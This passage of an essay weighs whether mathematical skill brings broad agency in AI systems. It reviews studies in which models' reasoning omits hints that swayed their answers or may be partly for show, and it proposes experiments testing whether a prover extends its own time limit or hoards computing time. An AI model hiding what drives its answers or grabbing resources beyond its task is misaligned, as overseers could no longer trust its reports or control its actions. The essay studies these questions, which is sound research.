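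In some tests, models' written working has left out things that influenced their answers. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, review experiments in which researchers added a hint to a question, such as a statement that an expert favours answer B. Models frequently gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The review also cites evidence that models may go on writing long after they have settled on an answer. But it reports findings that the working tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. Models probably need it more often in hard mathematics than in easy questions.

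Du and colleagues then measured how much each step in a model's working mattered. Let V(s) be the probability that the model reaches its original final answer if it restarts from the text s, and let Q(s, a) be the same probability after it adds the step a. The importance of the step is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

They estimated these probabilities by having small Qwen3 models continue 50 times from each point. In one geometry problem, the model's output raised the possibility of an error in the problem setup, and the probability didn't change. A later remark raised the possibility of an error in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%, because the model had found a wrong sign. Both remarks express doubt, and their wording doesn't show that only one of them affected the probability.

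They also asked larger language models to pick out the important steps by reading the text. These judges did better than guessing from how rare such steps are, but much worse than the limit set by measurement noise. A specially trained judge came close to that limit for wrong answers but stayed far from it for correct ones. So when GPT-5 labels a sentence in ThinkARM as verifying, it identifies what the sentence is about, but the check may have had no effect.

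Du and colleagues also go too far in concluding that, with reasoning switched on, more problems were effectively solved before the working began. The share of answers for which the smallest model was more likely than not to succeed from the first step did rise from 24% to 61%. But each of the 50 continuations included its own working. Someone who can reliably do long division on paper has a high chance of success before writing anything down, but would fail without the paper. To test whether the model had already solved a problem, the researchers would have to ask for the answer immediately, with no working.

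Models' hidden computation complicates the evidence on both sides of the debate. Visible loops of exploring and checking could be partly for show, which would weaken the evidence that models search as people do. A short, direct answer could also hide a search inside the network, so brevity doesn't support Ngo's picture of pattern recognition either.

### Why success in mathematics doesn't settle the matter

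In 2021 Yudkowsky noted that programs had not yet mastered mathematics. By 2026 they were working on famous open questions. Li, Kargupta and colleagues mention an OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, among the complex skills that language models have mastered. OpenAI reported a proof of "blowup", meaning roughly that the solution breaks down after a finite time because some quantity in it grows without limit. Whether a smooth flow can do this by itself is another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. Li, Kargupta and colleagues add that models still fail at simple variants of things they can do, such as multiplication.

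Mathematicians can judge an AI model's proof without knowing how the model found it, so research-level mathematics from an AI could be solid evidence of strong problem solving. It would still provide little evidence about whether strong problem solving brings broad agency, because of how companies train the leading models.

Training usually starts with a large amount of human writing. The people who wrote it wanted things, made plans and dealt with rivals, and a model that learns to continue their text may pick up some of this along with their mathematics. Companies then train the model on mathematical problems, and also on long practical tasks such as fixing software or using a computer, because customers will pay for those. If the model proves theorems and also carries out projects over many hours, its agency could come from the mathematics, the human writing or the practice on long tasks,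 so mathematical skill and agency are confounded, as they are in people.

Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky can say that the same systems became good at proofs and at acting in the world at about the same time, as one would expect if both skills draw on the same patterns. Someone who agrees with Ngo can reply that companies worked hard to make these systems agentic, and wouldn't have needed to if learning mathematics had made them so. Comparing more models of this kind won't settle the disagreement, because a company with more money and better methods will produce a model that is better at both, whether or not either skill depends on the other.

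### A system trained on mathematics alone

A system that had learned only mathematics would remove the confound. AlphaGeometry, published in 2024 by Trieu Trinh and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, is one narrow example. Its language model trained from scratch on 100 million artificial geometry examples, with no human proofs or ordinary text. The model suggests extra points and lines to draw, and a separate program works out what follows from them. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, compared with about 26 for an average gold medallist. Nobody has reason to think it wants anything. But it is closer to the shallow prover Yudkowsky had already conceded was possible than to the deeper mathematical mind Ngo imagined.

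The system needed here would cover most of mathematics at research level. Its makers could follow Ngo's suggestion to have one network propose theorems and another prove them, with a computer checking the proofs. They would have to write everything in a formal language, because even a mathematics textbook contains sentences about people. They would also have to decide what counts as mathematics. A network that has proved theorems about bargaining has learned something about agents, so it would be sensible to train one version with game theory and economics and another without them.

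Once the prover was strong, the researchers could train it on new tasks in the same formal language, such as scheduling deliveries, managing scarce supplies and playing negotiation games against simulated opponents. They would compare how much training it needed with how much an untrained network of the same size needed. This would be a fair test of Yudkowsky's claim about red and blue cars, which concerned how closely one skill is related to another. He should expect the prover to have a large head start, including in the negotiation games. Ngo could accept a head start in scheduling, which is mostly search, but should expect a much smaller one in dealing with other minds.

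Quick learning alone wouldn't show broad agency. To look for that, the researchers could put the prover in a simulated computer where it could change things other than its proof, such as its time limit, and never directly reward it for those changes. A prover that extended its time limit to finish a proof would be removing an obstacle, as Wiles did when he hid his work from his colleagues. A prover that kept collecting computing time after finishing the proof would be much more worrying.

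The prover's strength would affect what the results meant. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that an AI about as clever as a village idiot, trained only on domains like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but that he worried more about one at Einstein's level. So he would not be surprised if a weak prover turned out to be harmless. A weak prover with a large head start at negotiation would be strong evidence for his view, and a prover better than any human mathematician with no head start would be strong evidence against it.

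A cheaper experiment could start from an ordinary language model that hasn't yet practised long tasks. Researchers would give one copy a lot of extra training in mathematics and another the same amount in something that needs little planning, such as translation, then set both the same week-long project. This would show whether learning mathematics makes a model more agentic when it has already been trained on human writing. It couldn't show what mathematics requires, because both copies would have learned about human goals before the experiment began.
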